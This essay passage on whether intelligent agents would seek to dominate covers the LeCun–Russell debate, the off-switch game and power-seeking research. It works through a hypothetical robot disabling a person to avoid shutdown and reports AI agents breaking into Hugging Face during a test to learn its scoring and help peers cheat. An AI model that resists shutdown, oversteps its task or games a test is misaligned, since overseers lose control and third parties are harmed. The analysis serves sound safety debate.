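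The correlations between intelligence and aggression, −0.09 to −0.20, are stronger than that. But most of these testosterone studies compare adults of the same sex, so they can't show how much testosterone contributes to the difference between men and women. Testosterone may have much of its effect before birth or at puberty, which a single dose in a laboratory can't reproduce.

### Harm that wins nobody a mate

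Every species reproduces, so the drive to reproduce can't by itself explain why chimpanzees kill more often than bonobos, or why hares rarely kill at all. The explanation has to come from the form competition takes, such as how many females one male can keep to himself, for how long, and whether killing a rival or an infant brings him more offspring.

Some human conquests fit this pattern. Tatiana Zerjal and colleagues (2003) found that about 8% of men across a large part of Asia carry nearly the same Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. They traced it to Mongolia about a thousand years ago and suggested that Genghis Khan and his male relatives had spread it, though nobody has his DNA to check. Theorists sometimes assume that war is linked to reproduction. The mathematical model in *Why war is a man's game*, for example, assumes that groups fight to seize reproductive opportunities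 from each other, so it can't be used to estimate how many real wars are fought for that reason.

Competition over reproduction doesn't explain the suffering caused by factory farming. A chicken farmer isn't competing with his chickens for mates. He earns money, which may help him marry and support children, but a florist's income may do the same, and selling flowers doesn't cause comparable suffering.

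Killing for an ideology is also hard to explain by competition over reproduction. Men who want more mates might kill other men and capture the women, as raiders in many societies have done. But the Nazis murdered Jewish women and children as well as men, and had made sex between Jews and other Germans a crime. Competition between groups may have left people ready to take sides, even over something as trivial as a preference for Klee or Kandinsky. That readiness doesn't explain why the Nazis chose the Jews, or why people in most countries at most times don't murder their neighbours.

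The people who ordered eugenic sterilisations were unlikely to have more children of their own as a result, so eugenics is a weaker example of reproductive competition than its purpose, controlling who had children, suggests. Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, was 86 and had no children when he ruled that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck.

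## Could an intelligent agent dominate others without wanting to?

If the wish to dominate evolved because it helped animals reproduce, an intelligent agent that had never needed to reproduce might not have it. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador made this argument in Scientific American in 2019. They were responding to fears that intelligent machines would take over the world, but much of their evidence came from animals.

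LeCun and Zador treat intelligence as a means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built the drive to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped an individual rise in rank and reproduce. LeCun and Zador think this history is why we associate intelligence with dominance. If we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they suggest, we might associate it with cooperation instead.

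Elephants are the better of their two examples. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females of the same species presumably have similar intelligence, so something else must explain the difference. The obvious candidate is competition over mates, perhaps acting partly through testosterone. Orangutans are a worse example because males often force females to mate, although LeCun later mentioned the species' "lack of domination behavior".

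Elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without trying to rule others. But an agent might seek power for a reason unrelated to any inherited desire for it.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, where several other researchers argued with him. In the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a commenter named Elliot Olds objects that power and survival help with almost any goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it could then make no more money. Power and survival would be instrumental goals for this machine, which means it would pursue them only because they help it achieve something else, as most people do with money.

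Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the point with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said that the robot would press the button however small the risk of being switched off, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

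Russell gave no numbers, but an example with numbers makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that there is a 10% chance of the person switching it off first, and that disabling the person costs the robot 0.01 in time and effort:

| What the robot does | Value to the robot |
|---|---|
| **Leaves the person alone** | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| **Disables the person** | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
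| **Disables the person, with a penalty of 0.20 for harm** | 1 − 0.01 − 0.20 = 0.79 |

A robot whose only goal is coffee disables the person, because disabling them is worth 0.99 and leaving them alone is worth 0.90. If its designers also make it count harm to the person as a loss of 0.20, disabling them is worth only 0.79, so the robot leaves them alone.

More generally, the robot disables the person if

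*p* × *V* > *c* + *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the person will switch the agent off, *V* is how much the agent values its goal, *c* is what it would lose by disabling the person, and *h* is how much it minds harming them.

Russell is right that the robot can attack someone without any urge to dominate, since the formula has no term for one. But LeCun and Zador are also right that intelligence doesn't supply the motive. A more intelligent robot might find an easier way to disable the person, which would lower *c*, but its intelligence doesn't determine *V* or *h*. A waiter who is late with an order could save time by locking a talkative colleague in the storeroom, but however clever he is, he doesn't do it, because he cares about things other than the order.

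People often dominate others as a means to something else, as Pizarro did to get gold and chicken farmers do to produce cheap meat.

### Retaliation and safeguards

Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor strategy, because other people would retaliate. If a robot without the penalty for harm attacks someone, and others have a chance *r* of stopping it before it delivers the coffee, then attacking is worth 0.99 − *r*, which is worse than not attacking when *r* is above 9%. The students who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma had a similar reason to cooperate.

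The threat of retaliation deters only an agent that others can stop. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent. He has a point, because such a robot could hold power over people against their interests without hurting them.

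LeCun thought the danger easy to avoid. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. He also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards were inadequate, he said, people could change the machine's goals, much as they use education and laws to change each other's behaviour. As a last resort, they could build a second machine specifically to defeat the first.

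In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a problem with relying on limited goals. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips might finish them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would carry on if it had nothing better to do. A robot sent to fetch coffee might likewise keep guarding the cup after delivering it.

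Safeguards can also be too weak for situations their designers didn't expect. A penalty of 0.20 restrains the robot when there is a 10% chance of someone switching it off. If the chance rises to 30%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.70 and disabling them is worth 0.79, so the robot attacks. It also attacks if the chance stays at 10% but the coffee is worth 3 instead of 1, because leaving the person alone is then worth 2.70 and disabling them 2.79.

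### Giving a machine the wrong goal

Designers may also choose the wrong goal. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments at once, which nobody had thought to forbid. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, said that there were too many exceptions like this to list, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before making it safe enough.

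Russell and LeCun also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it was normal, because societies always have to correct their incentives when bad side effects appear.

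This disagreement is partly about how much time people will have to correct mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who tried to summarise both sides, thought that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. Bengio worried that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave people less time to react. Facebook could change its software because the software didn't resist, but the robot in Russell's example has a reason to resist, since it will fetch less coffee if someone reprograms it to make tea.

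Russell suggested building machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows how this could help. Suppose a robot wants whatever is best for a person, and thinks a plan has a 60% chance of doing them 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing them 1 unit of harm. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot lets the person switch it off, and the person does so only when the plan would be harmful, the average is 0.6, so the robot does better by not disabling its off switch. This is still true if the person decides wrongly a tenth of the time, since the average is then 0.5.

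A robot that was certain its plan was good would reason differently, because going ahead would be worth 1 and letting the same fallible person decide only 0.9. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people aren't perfectly rational, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is at least somewhat uncertain. People can go wrong in this way too. A father who is sure he knows what is best for his adult daughter may run her life out of love, and the more certain he is, the less reason he sees to ask her.

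### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's paper also contains the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom imagines an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

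The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each one is, so it is compatible with the finding that people with higher test scores express slightly less prejudice. Bostrom points out that human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains. A correlation among people may therefore be weak evidence about a mind with a different origin.

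Göring showed that a highly intelligent person can have murderous aims, but we can't infer from his case or from the orthogonality thesis how likely an intelligent agent is to have such aims. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goals may be possible in principle but hard to build in practice.

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise that certain goals are mistaken and give them up. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about pain in the normal way, except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner and, for example, book all his dental work for Tuesdays.

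Bostrom can give this answer because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. Müller and Cannon object that human intelligence also includes reflecting on one's goals, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. It is still an open question whether agents that plan well also tend to reflect on their goals and, if they do, whether they become kinder.

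### Wanting power and going after it

Bostrom also argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals will often want some of the same things as means to those goals. He lists staying alive, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He doesn't think agents need to feel a drive towards any of these. Most adults, for example, file tax returns to avoid getting into trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

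He also accepts that these things aren't always useful. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank to get rich, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that to show intelligent agents are likely to seize total power, one would have to show that they want it enough to accept what it would do to everyone else.

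This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous. It is less reassuring about an agent that has only one goal or cares only slightly about other people. In the coffee example, a bank robber is someone with a low *h* or a very high *V*, and such people exist.

The best-known attempt to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The basic idea is that keeping options open suits most goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent is equally likely to prefer any one of them. If one path leads to the first outcome and another lets the agent choose among the other three, there is a three in four chance that the second path is better for the agent.

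But gaining power can also leave an agent worse off, as the paper shows. Suppose three agents have different goals. A promotion would be worth 10 to the first agent and 3 to each of the others, while staying in the same job is worth 4 to all three. The promotion is worth more on average (5.3 against 4), but two of the three agents do better without it.

It isn't always clear which choice brings more power, either. A general can do things that a billionaire can't, and vice versa, so which position is more useful depends on one's goals. For reasons like this, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that it often won't help us predict what an agent will do. The idea is more helpful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute power, because someone who could do everything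 the general and the billionaire can do would be better placed to achieve any goal.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. But according to Tarsney, he doesn't think they would generally seek power.

### Agents that have never reproduced

AI systems are the closest thing we have to intelligent agents with no history of reproduction. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had AI models play a game in which each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who contributes loses 50 points by doing so, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, which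 reasons at length before it answers, contributed in only 20. With reasoning, contributions fell from 100 to 2 for Google's models, but only from 99 to 93 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Longer reasoning was therefore associated with more selfish choices, but the size of the difference varied greatly between models. Because these models learned from human writing, the results can't show how intelligence would behave without human influence. Li and Shirado suspect that people trained the models to be generous, and that the models' selfishness may come from reasoning methods that researchers first developed to beat people at poker.

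In 2019, LeCun could still say that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents its own strategies in the real world. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They did harm in pursuit of another goal, with no sign of hatred, though this wasn't domination. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds, but the Hugging Face attack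 shows that an agent can recognise that something is wrong and still do it. Helping one's peers is also a very human motive, which the agents may have learned from human writing. A cleaner test would need an agent that understood the world equally well but had learned nothing from people, and nobody has built one.

### Why gorillas depend on people

Russell's "gorilla problem" compares humanity's possible future with the present situation of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. The people who harm them rarely hate them. Farmers clear forest because they need land, and a logging company would cut down the same trees if no gorillas lived there. Hunters set snares for antelope, and gorillas get caught in them too.

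The comparison shows that a large gap in power can endanger the weaker side even when the stronger side wishes it no harm. But we can't predict from it how the stronger side will behave. In the Virunga mountains, for example, people used their power to protect gorillas.

People gained this power by accumulating knowledge, cooperating in huge numbers and multiplying, so it is also misleading to say that they have it because they are more intelligent. An unarmed person, however clever, can't overpower a silverback. People with brains like ours lived alongside gorillas in Africa for tens of thousands of years without guns or chainsaws, and the gorillas survived. A new kind of intelligent agent might at first have no accumulated knowledge, allies or numbers, but it might be able to read everything people have written, and so start with knowledge that took us thousands of years to collect.

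People also harm gorillas partly because humans evolved to eat meat and to feed their children, which takes farmland. A machine needs neither meat nor farmland, although Bostrom would reply that it could still use land and materials for almost any goal. Gorillas also had no say in what humans would want, while people who build a machine can try to choose its goals and test it before they rely on it. Russell and LeCun disagree about how likely this is to work, and the comparison with gorillas can't resolve their disagreement.

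The choice of animal matters too. Dogs depend on people even more than gorillas do, and there are hundreds of millions of them, many well fed and much loved. There are more chickens than dogs, but most chickens die within weeks of hatching.
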